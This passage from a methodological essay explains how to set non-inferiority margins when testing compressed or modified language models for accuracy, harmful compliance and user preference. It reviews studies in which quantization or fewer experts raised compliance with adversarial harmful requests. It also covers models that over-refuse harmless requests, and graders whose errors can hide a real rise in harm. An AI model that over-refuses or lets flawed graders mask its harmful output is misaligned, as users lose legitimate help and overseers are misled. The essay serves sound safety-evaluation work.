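The results were erratic. On SeqQA, a set of 600 questions about biological sequences, the margin was 0.23 pp because two runs of the original agent happened to agree closely. On BixBench-Verified-50, which has 50 data analysis tasks, it was 2.8 pp. Each margin equals about 1.4 questions or tasks. Another benchmark had only one usable baseline run, so it had no margin and no verdict. The formula also makes the standard stricter as the developer collects more baseline runs. With 20 runs instead of five, the margin would halve, even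 though nothing would have changed for the agent's users.

### Does a noisier test earn a looser margin?

The main objection to noise-based margins is that they reward poor measurement. A developer who tests on fewer tasks gets noisier scores, and so a larger margin. The numbers from Mitra and colleagues allow a rough check of this. If they had used a quarter of the tasks, random differences would have been about twice as large, and so would a margin based on them. The table gives approximate chances of passing, assuming normally distributed errors.

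| True effect of the change | 155 tasks, 3.18 pp margin | 39 tasks, margin recalculated as 6.36 pp | 39 tasks, margin kept at 3.18 pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 34% | 34% | 15% |
| Loss of 4 pp | 2% | 12% | 4% |

The objection is mostly right. With a recalculated margin, the smaller test is no harder for a harmless change to pass, and a change that loses 4 percentage points is about five times as likely to pass. This removes the main safeguard of non-inferiority testing, which is that a small run usually fails. But a noise-based margin isn't necessarily easy to meet, because the confidence interval widens along with it. In the actual study, the new method had to score about 1.1 percentage points higher than the best earlier one to pass.

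The best reply is that a margin smaller than the noise is useless. Hou and colleagues included a control that ran their decision software without letting it intervene. On BixBench-Verified-50, this control scored 3.0 pp below the original, with an interval that reached −9.2 pp, so an essentially unchanged agent would have failed the non-inferiority test even with the 2.8 pp margin. Another argument is that users already tolerate some variation between runs, so a loss of the same size should not bother them.

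The second part of this reply is weak because variation between runs goes in both directions and averages out over many requests, whereas the loss from a worse build persists. With enough items, this variation is also much smaller than these margins. It was at most 0.14 pp in the reruns by Kübler and colleagues. Most of the 3.18 pp probably reflects the small number of tasks rather than anything users would notice.

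The first part is sound, but it only justifies a minimum. If the unchanged baseline would often fail, the developer should add items or runs until it passes reliably. Widening the margin instead would make the test easier to pass, but the test would no longer answer the original question. Mitra and colleagues correctly conclude that any loss is "smaller than the experiment can resolve", but a developer still has to decide whether the extra speed justifies a loss of up to 3.18 pp. The European Medicines Agency's guideline on choosing a margin always requires both kinds of justification, statistical and clinical.

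The same problem could arise with Chen and Pan's rule, because it sets the margin at half the improvement or two standard errors, whichever is larger. If the improvement from outside judging had been 4 points and two standard errors had been 5, the margin would have been 5 points, and a method that lost the whole improvement could have passed. Half the improvement was always the larger quantity in their study, so this did not affect the results. A safer rule would keep the margin at half the improvement and require enough data to test it.

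### Conventional margins

Many margins are round numbers that other people have used, most often 2 or 3 pp. Makers of compressed models often report "99% recovery", meaning that the compressed model keeps 99% of the original's score. As a margin, this would allow a loss of 0.7 pp from a baseline of 70%.

The best-known formal version is in MLPerf, a set of industry benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware and software. Vendors could gain speed by sacrificing accuracy, so each test has a quality target. In the results tables of MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference*, the target for image classification with the ResNet-50 model is 99% of the 32-bit version's accuracy of 76.46%. An entry must therefore reach about 75.7%, which permits a loss of 0.76 percentage points.

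In the April 2025 round, more entrants used 4-bit number formats, and AIwire (2025) reported that their results still had to meet these accuracy targets. A shared target lets buyers compare systems that have all met the same standard. It is less suitable for a decision about one product, since 99% of a ResNet-50 score is not based on what that product's users need. The target also applies to the measured score, with no allowance for sampling error, so meeting it does not establish non-inferiority.

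A conventional margin has the practical advantage that the analyst can't easily adjust it to suit the results. It also makes studies comparable. Singh could apply one 2 pp margin to 16 published claims because the margin did not depend on each product's circumstances.

Borrowing a margin from an unrelated field is harder to defend. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a detector of AI-generated speech was equally accurate for different speakers and topics. It justified a margin of 2 pp partly by listing three clinical trials with margins of 3.5, 8 and 12 pp. But those margins depended on the diseases and treatments being studied. The 8 pp margin, for example, applied to the share of children who need a second course of antibiotics, which is no guide to how many fake phone calls a detector may miss.

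### Percentage points or a share of the score

A margin of 2 percentage points is absolute, while "99% recovery" is relative to the baseline's score. A developer can also limit the increase in errors relative to the baseline's error rate. How the three rules compare in strictness depends greatly on whether the baseline is strong or weak.

| Rule | Lowest acceptable score if the baseline scores 90% | Lowest acceptable score if the baseline scores 30% |
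|---|---|---|
| Lose at most 2 pp | 88% | 28% |
| Keep at least 99% of the score | 89.1% | 29.7% |
| Make at most 10% more errors | 89% | 23% |

The absolute margin allows 20 extra errors per 1,000 answers in both cases, so it is the natural choice when each error has a cost, as in the break-even calculation. At a baseline accuracy of 90%, it can raise the error rate by one-fifth, from 10% to 12%, but at 30% the rise is from 70% to 72%, which few users would notice.

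For very accurate systems, a difference of 2 pp can be large. The speech detector was right 98.7% of the time for speakers from the eastern United States and 97.7% of the time for those from the west. Müller and colleagues counted this as equivalent because the interval for the difference, 0.3 to 1.7 pp, was within 2 pp. But the error rates were 1.3% and 2.3%, so the detector was wrong almost 80% more often for western speakers. Whether that matters depends on the use, but a margin based on error rates would have drawn attention to it.

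Relative margins have the opposite problem with weak baselines, where they can be too small to test. Keeping 99% of a 30% score allows a loss of only 0.3 pp. The number of items needed grows with the inverse square of the margin. At the same discordance rate, a test at 0.3 pp therefore needs about 44 times as many items as one at 2 pp, and few benchmarks have that many.

Guessing also distorts recovery figures. If the baseline scores 30% on four-option questions, a build that has lost all its knowledge and scores 25% by guessing still "recovers" 83% of the baseline's score. The baseline's advantage over guessing is only 5 pp, so a margin of 2 pp would allow the build to lose two-fifths of it. For such a benchmark, the developer should set the margin as a share of the advantage over guessing or, better, find easier questions.

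Researchers can avoid most of these surprises by stating in the plan the margin in percentage points, the expected baseline score, and the increase in errors the margin would allow.

### One average for several benchmarks

Developers often test a model on several benchmarks and compare the averages. Suppose a build matches its original on four benchmarks and loses 8 pp on a fifth, which tests mathematics. The average loss is 1.6 pp, so with enough test items the build could pass a 2 pp margin, even though users who need mathematics would get a much worse model.

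In the study by Hou and colleagues, averaging hides a clear loss on one of three benchmarks. One of the decision models they added to their agent, a commercial model called JEV, raised the score on SeqQA by only 0.1 pp. It lowered the score on seqqa2, a newer set of sequence questions, by 3.8 pp, with an interval for the loss from 1.8 to 6.0 pp. On questions about laboratory protocols, the score was 3.2 pp higher, though that gain could be due to chance. The average over the three benchmarks is a loss of about 0.2 pp, or 0.9 pp if each benchmark is weighted by its number of questions.

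Hou and colleagues avoided the problem by judging each benchmark separately, but every benchmark then needs enough items for its own test. A harmless build with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests also has only a 33% chance of passing them all. A reasonable compromise is a tight margin for the average and a looser one, perhaps 5 percentage points, for each benchmark. Any ability essential to the product should have its own tight margin.

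Averages over models can mislead in the same way. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) tested four open models on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K before and after 4-bit quantization. Llama lost 2.1 pp, Qwen 3.4 pp and Gemma 5.0 pp, but Mistral lost 18 pp, falling from 54.5% to 36.5%. The average loss across the four models would greatly understate the loss for anyone using Mistral.

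Bhandari and Wade's work also shows why a reader needs to know which difference a margin applies to. They tested whether steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, reduces accuracy more in a quantized model. They set an equivalence margin of 3 pp for the difference in accuracy loss. Across three models at 8 bits, the 90% interval ran from −2.6 to 0.7 pp, which is within the margin. But in the same runs, 8-bit Mistral scored 4.6 pp below the 16-bit version before any steering. The equivalence result therefore applies only to the effect of steering and doesn't show that 8-bit models match their originals. Bhandari and Wade recommend reporting the unsteered scores next to every comparison of this kind.

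### Margins in recent studies, and the choice of 2 pp

The studies below all date from 2026. Some tested for non-inferiority and others for equivalence.

| Study | Comparison | Margin | Reason for the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidence Is Not a Promise* | Accuracy of decision models | 2 pp | The smallest difference that a comparison on 2,000 items could resolve |
| Müller and colleagues | One speech detector across speakers and topics | 2 pp | Tighter than three clinical trials, and close to the sampling noise |
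| Bhandari and Wade | Cost of steering in quantized and 16-bit models | 3 pp | Fixed in advance, together with a power analysis |
| Patodiya | 4-bit and 16-bit coding models | 3 pp | Chosen after seeing the data |
| Mitra and colleagues | Agent with and without shortened reasoning | 3.18 pp | The largest of four differences that should have been zero |
| Hou and colleagues | Agent with and without a decision model | 0.23 pp on SeqQA, 2.8 pp on BixBench-Verified-50 | Variation between runs of the original agent |
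| Chen and Pan | Image generators with few or all images judged from outside | 1.90 to 5.55 points | Half the benefit of judging every image, or two standard errors if larger |

None of these reasons is based on how much a loss would harm users. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* acknowledges that its margin reflects "the resolution of the measurement, not [...] a cost", and it advises a smaller one for anyone whose errors have serious consequences. The table is a small selection and can't show what most researchers do, but it suggests that a declared margin may not represent an acceptable loss.

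The first two methods support a 2 pp margin for the invented 4-bit build. The saving justifies a loss of up to 2.5 pp, so a loss within the margin still leaves some net benefit. A 2 pp loss also keeps three-quarters of the original's 8 pp advantage over the smaller model that would fit in the same memory. The margin is larger than typical noise, since two runs of the same model on 1,000 items usually differ by no more than about 1 pp, and a larger benchmark would reduce that difference. Although 2 pp is a common choice, that is not a reason to use it here.

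The developer should state the margin's limits. If the original scores 70%, a build at the margin would score 68%, make about 7% more errors and keep 97% of the original's score, so a pass would not justify advertising "99% recovery". If errors turned out to cost 20 cents instead of 10, the margin would be too wide. The developer should find that out during the pilot run, before the final results exist.

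## Choosing the margin for an increase in harmful compliance

The plan allows the hypothetical 4-bit build to raise harmful compliance by up to 1 percentage point. The reasoning behind the 2-point accuracy margin doesn't apply here, because harmful answers are much rarer than wrong ones, and the damage they do is usually greater and varies more.

Suppose the baseline model gives harmful answers to 0.5% of harmful requests and the modified model to 1.5%. The rate has risen by only 1 percentage point, but it has tripled. Every 100,000 harmful requests would produce 1,500 harmful answers instead of 500.

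The build saves $2.50 per 1,000 answers, or $250 per 100,000. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 requests include 100 harmful ones, and a 1 pp rise in harmful compliance adds one harmful answer. The saving covers the harm only if such an answer costs less than $250 on average. That amount is more than enough to cover an offensive joke, but far too little to cover instructions that help someone injure people. Much of the harm also falls on people who never use the product and gain nothing from the saving.

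### Why a capability pass cannot stand in

A build can keep its output quality and still refuse far fewer harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of six small models and various number formats. In nine of them, quality improved or fell by no more than 2 pp, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 pp. Seven of the nine were among the 11 builds made with GPTQ or AWQ, two popular 4-bit methods. The GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, for example, gained 8.5 pp in quality and lost 68 pp in refusals.

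The quality measure was BERTScore, which compares the wording of an answer with a reference text, so it is weaker evidence of capability than an accuracy benchmark. Kadadekar also applied the 2 pp limit to measured scores, without a formal equivalence test. In one of the nine cases, a 3-bit build, the refusal rate fell by 13.6 pp on the main measure. When a language model judged the answers, however, no 3-bit build changed by more than 8.2 pp, which is below the 10 pp cutoff for a serious fall. The largest changes among the GPTQ and AWQ builds were above 50 pp on both measures.

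Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, found the same problem with accuracy benchmarks. They studied mixture-of-experts models, which process each token (a word or part of a word) with a few of many small subnetworks called experts. An operator can make such a model faster by running about two-thirds of the usual number of experts. Across eight models, this lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 1.8 pp, and by only 0.6 pp on Qwen1.5-MoE. But on harmful requests in an adversarial format, meant to discourage refusal, Qwen1.5-MoE's compliance rate went from 46.6% to 65.0%, a rise of 18.4 pp. The rate also rose for OLMoE, by 9.5 pp, and for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, by 6.6 pp.

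This is probably because the start of a reply largely determines whether the model refuses. Of the 101 replies that became harmful on Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 differed from the original model's reply at the first token. A change that affects the first tokens can turn a refusal into a harmful answer while barely affecting the model's knowledge.

A loss of accuracy also does not predict a loss of safety. A 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts, yet its harmful compliance fell by 8.5 pp. A study of medical models, *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026), found that Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy best at 4 bits but lost 17.8% of its refusals. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, after fine-tuning on harmless data, compliance with harmful requests varied widely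 even where capability was stable.

The test needs both plainly worded and adversarial requests, with results reported separately for each. Qwen1.5-MoE answered 7.6% of plainly worded harmful requests both before and after the change, so a test without adversarial prompts would have missed the problem.

### A difference or a ratio

A developer can limit the rise in harmful compliance either in percentage points or as a multiple of the baseline rate. The table shows the highest rate that each of three rules would allow at three baseline rates. The first baseline is invented, and the other two are Qwen1.5-MoE's rates on plain and adversarial requests.

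| Baseline rate | Rise of at most 1 pp | Rise of at most 3 pp | At most 1.5 times the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 3.5% | 0.75% |
| 7.6% | 8.6% | 10.6% | 11.4% |
| 46.6% | 47.6% | 49.6% | 69.9% |

The ratio rule is far too loose when the baseline is high. Qwen1.5-MoE's measured rate rose to 65.0%, which would be within the limit because it is only 1.4 times the baseline.

When the baseline rate is low, a margin on the absolute difference can allow a large relative increase. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, used an equivalence margin of 5 pp. On harmful requests without adversarial help, a 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B raised harmful compliance from 1.6% to 4.3%. The 95% interval for the rise, 1.2 to 4.3 pp, was entirely within the margin, although the new rate was 2.7 times the baseline.

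As with accuracy, the difference is usually the better basis for a margin, because it determines how many more harmful answers people receive. The main argument for a ratio is that people can try again. If attempts were independent, someone who asked ten times would get at least one harmful answer 5% of the time at a compliance rate of 0.5%, and 14% of the time at 1.5%. At 46%, they would almost certainly get one even without an increase.

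A combined rule could require the build to meet both a 1 pp limit and a 1.5-times limit. The ratio limit would be stricter whenever the baseline is below 2%, but a stricter limit takes more prompts to test. At a baseline of 0.5%, the ratio allows a rise of only 0.25 pp, which takes about 16 times as many prompts to test as 1 pp at the same discordance rate.

A ratio also depends on which outcome the developer counts. When quantized to 4 bits, the medical model Meditron-7B refused 7.3% of harmful requests, down from 10.2%. In relative terms, refusals fell by 28%, but compliance rose by only 3% if every other reply was compliant.

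The hypothetical plan keeps the difference margin of 1 percentage point. The developer should state next to it that an increase of this size would triple a baseline harmful compliance rate of 0.5%. Tripling the rate may be acceptable for requests where an answer does little damage, but it is hard to defend for the most dangerous ones.

### Stricter margins for graver requests

Safety benchmarks often count every harmful answer equally. For example, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used a request about how to post ten fake reviews of a rival bar, which counted as much as any other request. If a build refused five more requests like that one and answered five more about making weapons, its harmful compliance rate would not change.

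To prevent this, the developer can sort the requests by severity before the run and give the most serious ones a separate, smaller margin, such as 0.1 pp. In principle, the margin for instructions that could help kill many people should be close to zero, because no saving on computing would compensate for even a few such answers. But it is hard to show that a build meets such a small margin.

The rise can't be larger than the build's own rate of harmful answers, so an upper bound on that rate is also an upper bound on the rise. If the build gives no harmful answers to n prompts, the bound at a one-sided α of 2.5% is the rate p that solves

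$$(1-p)^n = 0.025, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3.7}{n}$$

A single harmful answer raises the 3.7 to about 5.6.

| Margin for the gravest requests | Prompts needed if the build gives no harmful answers | Prompts needed if it gives one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pp | 370 | 560 |
| 0.1 pp | 3,700 | 5,600 |
| 0.01 pp | 37,000 | 56,000 |

Few developers have thousands of distinct prompts about the most serious harms. The main test by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used 472 requests of all kinds. Twagirayezu and Mitra separated medical conversations by risk, and their most serious group, emergencies, had only 19 items. The advice quality score of 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B fell by 27% on these items, from 0.289 to 0.212, compared with 3% over all the conversations. This could be a serious loss that is not visible in the average, but the 95% interval for the original model's score alone ran from 0.09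 to 0.49, and they rightly treat the result as preliminary. Even if a model refused all of 19 harmful prompts, the 95% interval for its harmful compliance rate would extend to almost 18%.

A near-zero margin can also fail a build that is no more harmful than the original. If the original's true rate of harmful answers is 0.05% on the most serious requests, an identical copy has about an 84% chance of giving at least one harmful answer across 3,700 prompts. Requiring no harmful answers is therefore reasonable only if the original almost never gives one. Otherwise the developer has to compare the two models request by request.

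With only a few hundred grave prompts, the developer can have a person read every newly harmful answer and hold the release until someone has explained it. This may catch a serious failure, but it doesn't establish non-inferiority at 0.1 pp, so the developer should also publish the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers. With 300 prompts and no harmful answers, that bound is about 1.2%.

### Margins of 3 and 5 pp in two studies

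Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also tested a remedy, SafeStart, against a margin. SafeStart runs all the usual experts while the model reads the prompt and writes its first eight tokens, then runs fewer. They collected 889 harmful requests not used in designing it and fixed the analysis before generating any answers. SafeStart would pass if the upper end of the 90% interval for the rise in harmful compliance, calculated with Tango's method for paired results, was below 3 pp.

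| Model | Rise with fewer experts throughout | Rise with SafeStart | Upper bound with SafeStart | Non-inferior at 3 pp? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 21.4 pp | 0.6 pp | 1.80 pp | yes |
| OLMoE | 10.3 pp | 0.8 pp | 2.10 pp | yes |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5.8 pp | 2.6 pp | 4.37 pp | not shown |

SafeStart clearly removes most of the problem on two models. The margin determines how reassuring the passes are, and the researchers set it after the first two models had run. None of the three models would pass with a 1 pp margin. A 3 pp rise would mean 3,000 more harmful answers per 100,000 harmful requests. For a product with a baseline of 0.5%, it would raise the rate to 3.5%, seven times the baseline.

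The margin is just above the noise the researchers measured. They reran each of seven unmodified models four times with the requests in a different order. Across 84 comparisons, the largest change in harmful compliance was 2.75 pp, an extreme case. Only four of the changes were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. With a second grader, the largest change was 3.39 pp, which exceeds the margin. As with accuracy, adding requests is the better response to such noise.

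Kaya compared 4-bit quantized builds of three small chat models with their originals, using a margin of 5 percentage points in either direction. One test used 562 harmful requests in a format that makes refusal difficult, and the other used 400 held-out adversarial prompts. A language model labelled whether each response complied. In the table, a positive number means that the quantized build complied more often than the original.

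| Model | 4-bit build, first test | 8-bit build, first test | 4-bit build, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 pp | +0.7 pp | −2.3 pp |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 pp | −1.2 pp | −10.3 pp |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 pp | −1.2 pp | +3.8 pp |

Only the 6.2 pp rise and the 10.3 pp fall were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The same kind of quantization made one model more compliant and another less compliant, though in different tests.

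The 8-bit builds were the control because they assign almost the same probabilities to text as the originals. They show how much the labels change when a model has barely changed. Rerunning the original was less informative because it produced identical text each time. With the 8-bit builds, the label changed on 3 to 10% of requests, but the overall rate of harmful compliance changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points. One newly harmful answer is therefore weak evidence of an effect from quantization, while a shift of 10 percentage points in the overall rate is strong evidence.

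In the first test, the 4-bit builds of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B were equivalent to their originals, with 90% intervals of −3.0 to 3.0 pp and −3.6 to 0.4 pp. With a non-inferiority margin of 1 pp, only Qwen3-4B would have passed. These results depend on the judge's labels, and Kaya found that the judge missed a lot of harm.

### What an imperfect grader does to the margin

Kaya labelled 400 pairs of replies from the first test by hand, without knowing which build had written which. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge found harmful content in 21.1% of replies from the original and 4-bit builds combined, while Kaya found it in 38.3%. The rise caused by quantization was 19.4 pp based on Kaya's labels, compared with 6.2 pp based on the judge's.

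Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it labels harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmless. If the true rate of harmful answers is θ, the grader reports

$$p = \text{sens}\cdot\theta + (1-\text{spec})(1-\theta) = (\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1)\,\theta + (1-\text{spec})$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the classical misclassification relationship. If the grader makes errors at the same rates on both models, the last term cancels when the developer subtracts one rate from the other:

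$$\text{observed change} = (\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1)\times\text{true change}$$

With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, the multiplier is 0.77, so a true rise of 1.3 pp appears as 1.0 pp.

*Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* explains that equal misclassification in both groups pulls the measured difference towards zero, which makes it harder to show that a treatment works but easier to show that one is non-inferior. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* gives an extreme case, in which an assessor who doesn't know which patients got which drug can still favour the new one by recording similar outcomes for everybody. Similarly, a grader that labels every answer harmless would pass every build. Running the grader on the control from the written plan, a model fine-tuned to refuse less, would reveal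 this fault.

To rule out a true rise of 1 pp with this grader, the developer would have to test the observed rise against a margin of 0.77 pp, which takes about 70% more prompts at the same discordance rate. The developer could instead keep the 1 pp margin for graded answers and state that it allows a true rise of 1.3 pp. The invented plan does this because it defines harmful compliance by the grader's labels.

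Many graders are less accurate than this one, especially on adversarial prompts. The grader for the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) labels 16.4% of hazardous responses safe and 37.9% of safe ones unsafe. Its multiplier is 0.46, so a true rise of 2 pp would appear as less than 1 pp. Kaya's figures imply a multiplier of about 0.45, mostly because the judge missed around half of the replies that humans had labelled harmful.

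Grader error is particularly damaging to ratio margins. If the true rate triples from 0.5% to 1.5%, the rate measured by a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 rises from 3.4% to 4.2%. That is an increase of less than a quarter, because most of the answers the grader labels harmful are false positives.

A developer can correct for these errors by estimating sensitivity and specificity on human-labelled answers, then solving the equation for θ, as described in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). *Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead adjusts the limit and leaves the measured rate unchanged. Both methods add uncertainty. In one example from *Noisy but Valid*, a text classifier with a true error rate of 41% passed a test against a 60% limit when the test used direct labels. When the test used a judge, with the limit adjusted to 56.3%, the result was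 inconclusive.

### When the grader treats the two models differently

The multiplier applies only if the grader's error rates are the same for both models. Suppose sensitivity is 0.80 for both, but specificity is 0.97 for the original and 0.98 for the build, perhaps because the build gives shorter answers with fewer alarming words. If the true rate rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, the graded rate falls from 3.4% to 3.2%, so the build appears slightly safer even though it gives three times as many harmful answers. When harmful answers are rare, a difference of 1 percentage point in specificity can hide a real rise as large as the margin or create a false one.

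*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which two equally safe systems appear to have harmful answer rates of 46% and 60%. A grader's error rates can differ between two systems even if it is consistent on each request. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) explains that a new version of an agent may succeed on tasks where success is harder to recognise. Similarly, a modified model's harmful answers may be vaguer than the original's and so easier to miss.

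Kaya's results are weak evidence of such a difference. With a multiplier of 0.45, a true rise of 19.4 pp should have appeared as about 8.7 pp, but the judge found 6.2 pp. The judge may have missed harm more often in the 4-bit build's replies than in the baseline's. The human estimate of 19.4 pp is too imprecise to tell, with an interval of 6.0 to 33.4 pp.

Correcting both models with error rates from only one of them can make the comparison worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used a language model to judge two models' answers to biology questions. The multiplier was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other, and using a shared correction led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. Fiedler recommends estimating the multiplier separately for each model before trusting a comparison.

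For a harm margin, this means that people must label answers from both the original and the build. They need to label some pairs on which the grader gave both answers the same label, as well as the discordant pairs, because the grader may have missed a harmful answer in a pair it called harmless on both sides. Kaya labelled every discordant pair and a random 25 from each group in which the grader had given both answers the same label. For Qwen2.5-3B, the grader had found no harm in either answer for 393 of the 562 requests, so each of the 25 labelled pairs stood for about 16. Finding one discordant pair among them would move the estimated rise by 2.8 pp, so a 1 pp margin needs a much larger sample from this group.

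The labels also need a precise definition of harm. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had two people label 587 responses. On Qwen1.5-MoE, the human labels showed a rise of 13.6 pp if only clearly harmful answers counted and 17.0 pp if partial compliance counted too. The automatic grader overstated the rise, at 18.4 pp. In Kaya's study, much of the disagreement came from replies that were cut off at 128 tokens just as they began to comply. The human labels counted these as harmful, while the judge tended not to because the harmful content itself never appeared. Such cutoffs should be less common with the longer limit in the invented plan.

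### Limits on over-refusal and incoherent answers

A build could pass any harm margin by refusing everything. The 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B reduced compliance with adversarial prompts by 10.3 percentage points, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests written in a similar style from 9.5% to 15.2%. Its refusal rate for ordinary harmless requests stayed about the same, so the test for over-refusal should include harmless requests that resemble adversarial ones.

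A fall in over-refusal may also mean that the model refuses less often in general, including when requests are harmful. With fewer experts, Qwen1.5-MoE refused 18.8% of harmless requests instead of 24.0%, but its harmful compliance on adversarial requests rose by 18.4 pp.

A model that can no longer understand requests can also look safe. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, sorted replies into harmful compliance, safe responses, failures to understand the request, and replies too garbled to classify. When Maddula made the requests hard to read, harmful compliance fell sharply, mostly because the models misunderstood them. A grader that checks only whether the model complied would have recorded an improvement in safety.

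Some graders make the opposite mistake and count repetitive text as harmful compliance. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues cut Qwen3-30B from eight experts to two, its GSM8K score fell from 92.7% to 3.1%. Harmful compliance on adversarial requests rose by 24.8 pp according to one grader but fell by 4.7 pp according to another. Of the 139 replies that the first grader newly labelled harmful, 65 were mostly repeated text.

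An accuracy test would catch a collapse like that, but it would miss some other cases of incoherence. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned models on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Accuracy on those tasks generally improved, but some of the models also began answering safety questions with a single letter or word. A widely used grader labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

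The harm grader in the invented plan therefore needs a separate label for incoherent replies, and the plan needs a limit on their increase. In the worst case, each additional incoherent reply replaces a harmful one, so a 1 pp rise in incoherent replies could hide a 1 pp rise in harmful compliance. A limit of 0.5 pp would halve the rise that could be hidden. For refusals of harmless requests, the developer might allow a rise of 2 pp, the same as the accuracy margin, since an unnecessary refusal is about as bad for the user as a wrong answer. Checking this limit requires a larger test than Kaya's 250 ordinary harmless requests. On those, Llama-3.2-3B's refusals fell by 0.4 pp, but the interval extended to a rise of 3.6 pp.

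## Choosing the margin for a loss of user preference

A model can stay accurate and safe and still become less pleasant to use, for instance because its answers turn curt or repetitive. Side-by-side judgements can detect this. A person or an AI judge sees one answer from each model to the same prompt, without knowing which model wrote which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. The modified model's preference score counts each tie as half a win:

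$$p = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac12\,\text{ties}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

Parity is a preference score of 50%. With a margin of 3 percentage points, the hypothetical 4-bit build passes if the lower confidence bound on its score is above 47%.

Some studies report wins minus losses instead, which doubles every difference. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested a watermark, a hidden pattern in a model's word choices that lets software recognise its text. People compared 6,000 pairs of answers from one model, with and without the watermark. The equivalence margin was 5 pp on wins minus losses, or 2.5 pp on the preference score. The watermarked answers scored 50.2%, with a 90% interval from 49.7 to 50.7%, well within the margin.

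Public leaderboards usually express preference in rating points, as in chess. The best known is Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, give the standard formula for the score that two ratings predict. Solving it for the rating difference gives

$$\text{rating difference} = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

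| Preference score | Rating difference | Losses minus wins, per 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | −7 | 20 |
| 48% | −14 | 40 |
| 47% | −21 | 60 |
| 45% | −35 | 100 |
| 40% | −70 | 200 |

A fall of 21 points can move a model down several places on a crowded leaderboard. In an experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), four other models ranked between two copies of the same model whose scores were 17 points apart.

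### What a tie does to the margin

Two builds can have the same preference score for very different reasons. These results are invented:

| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Preference score | Score without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build A | 470 | 0 | 530 | 47% | 47% |
| Build B | 20 | 900 | 80 | 47% | 20% |

Judges always see a difference between Build A and the original, but they disagree about which is better. They rarely see a difference between Build B and the original, but when they do, they prefer the original four times out of five. Build B's results suggest a specific fault, such as broken tables, and the developer should read the 80 comparisons it lost to find the fault.

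If t is the share of ties and q is the score without them, then

$$p - 50\% = (1-t)\,(q - 50\%)$$

With few ties, p and q are almost the same. With 80% ties, a 3 pp margin on p allows q to fall by 15 pp, from 50% to 35%.

How ties are counted can decide whether a model passes. In English, the watermarked answers won 124 comparisons, lost 146 and tied 1,730. Counting each tie as half a win gives a score of 49.5%, with a 95% interval of about 48.6 to 50.3%, which would pass a floor of 47%. Dropping the ties gives 45.9%, with an interval of about 40 to 52%, which would fail. Lee (2026) drops ties in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* because they don't show which model is better. For a release decision, counting them as half makes more sense, since a user who can't choose between two answers loses nothing by getting either.

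The test procedure also affects the number of ties. Sander and colleagues had three people judge each pair and counted the pair as a tie when no two agreed. This rule produced 706 of the 4,737 ties. In another 1,157, most of the judges had called both answers bad, so these ties do not indicate good answers. The written plan should therefore fix the options that judges can choose from and the rule for combining their votes.

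The choice of prompts also affects how large a loss appears. Tang and colleagues found that 30 to 40% of the votes in three Arena datasets were draws, and that draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. A developer who fills the test with easy questions will get more ties, which will make any loss look smaller. A random sample of real user prompts avoids this.

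Researchers disagree about whether ties also show that two models are close in quality. Tang and colleagues found almost no link between draws and the difference in ratings. Lee found a clear link, with a median tie rate of 11.4% over all model pairs with enough votes and 21.1% among closely matched pairs. Lee's rates are much lower than Tang's, so the two may have counted different votes as ties. Either way, the developer should expect many ties, because a build and its original often give similar answers. The watermark test, which also compared two versions of one model, had a tie rate of 79%.

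### Where to put the floor

Users notice individual answers that are worse than they expected, not a preference score of 47%. To connect the two, a developer can make several builds with increasing compression, measure each one's preference score, and give each to a small share of users. The floor for the preference score should be above the point at which users start to repeat their questions or leave. This is expensive, but it is the only method here that measures how a loss of preference affects users.

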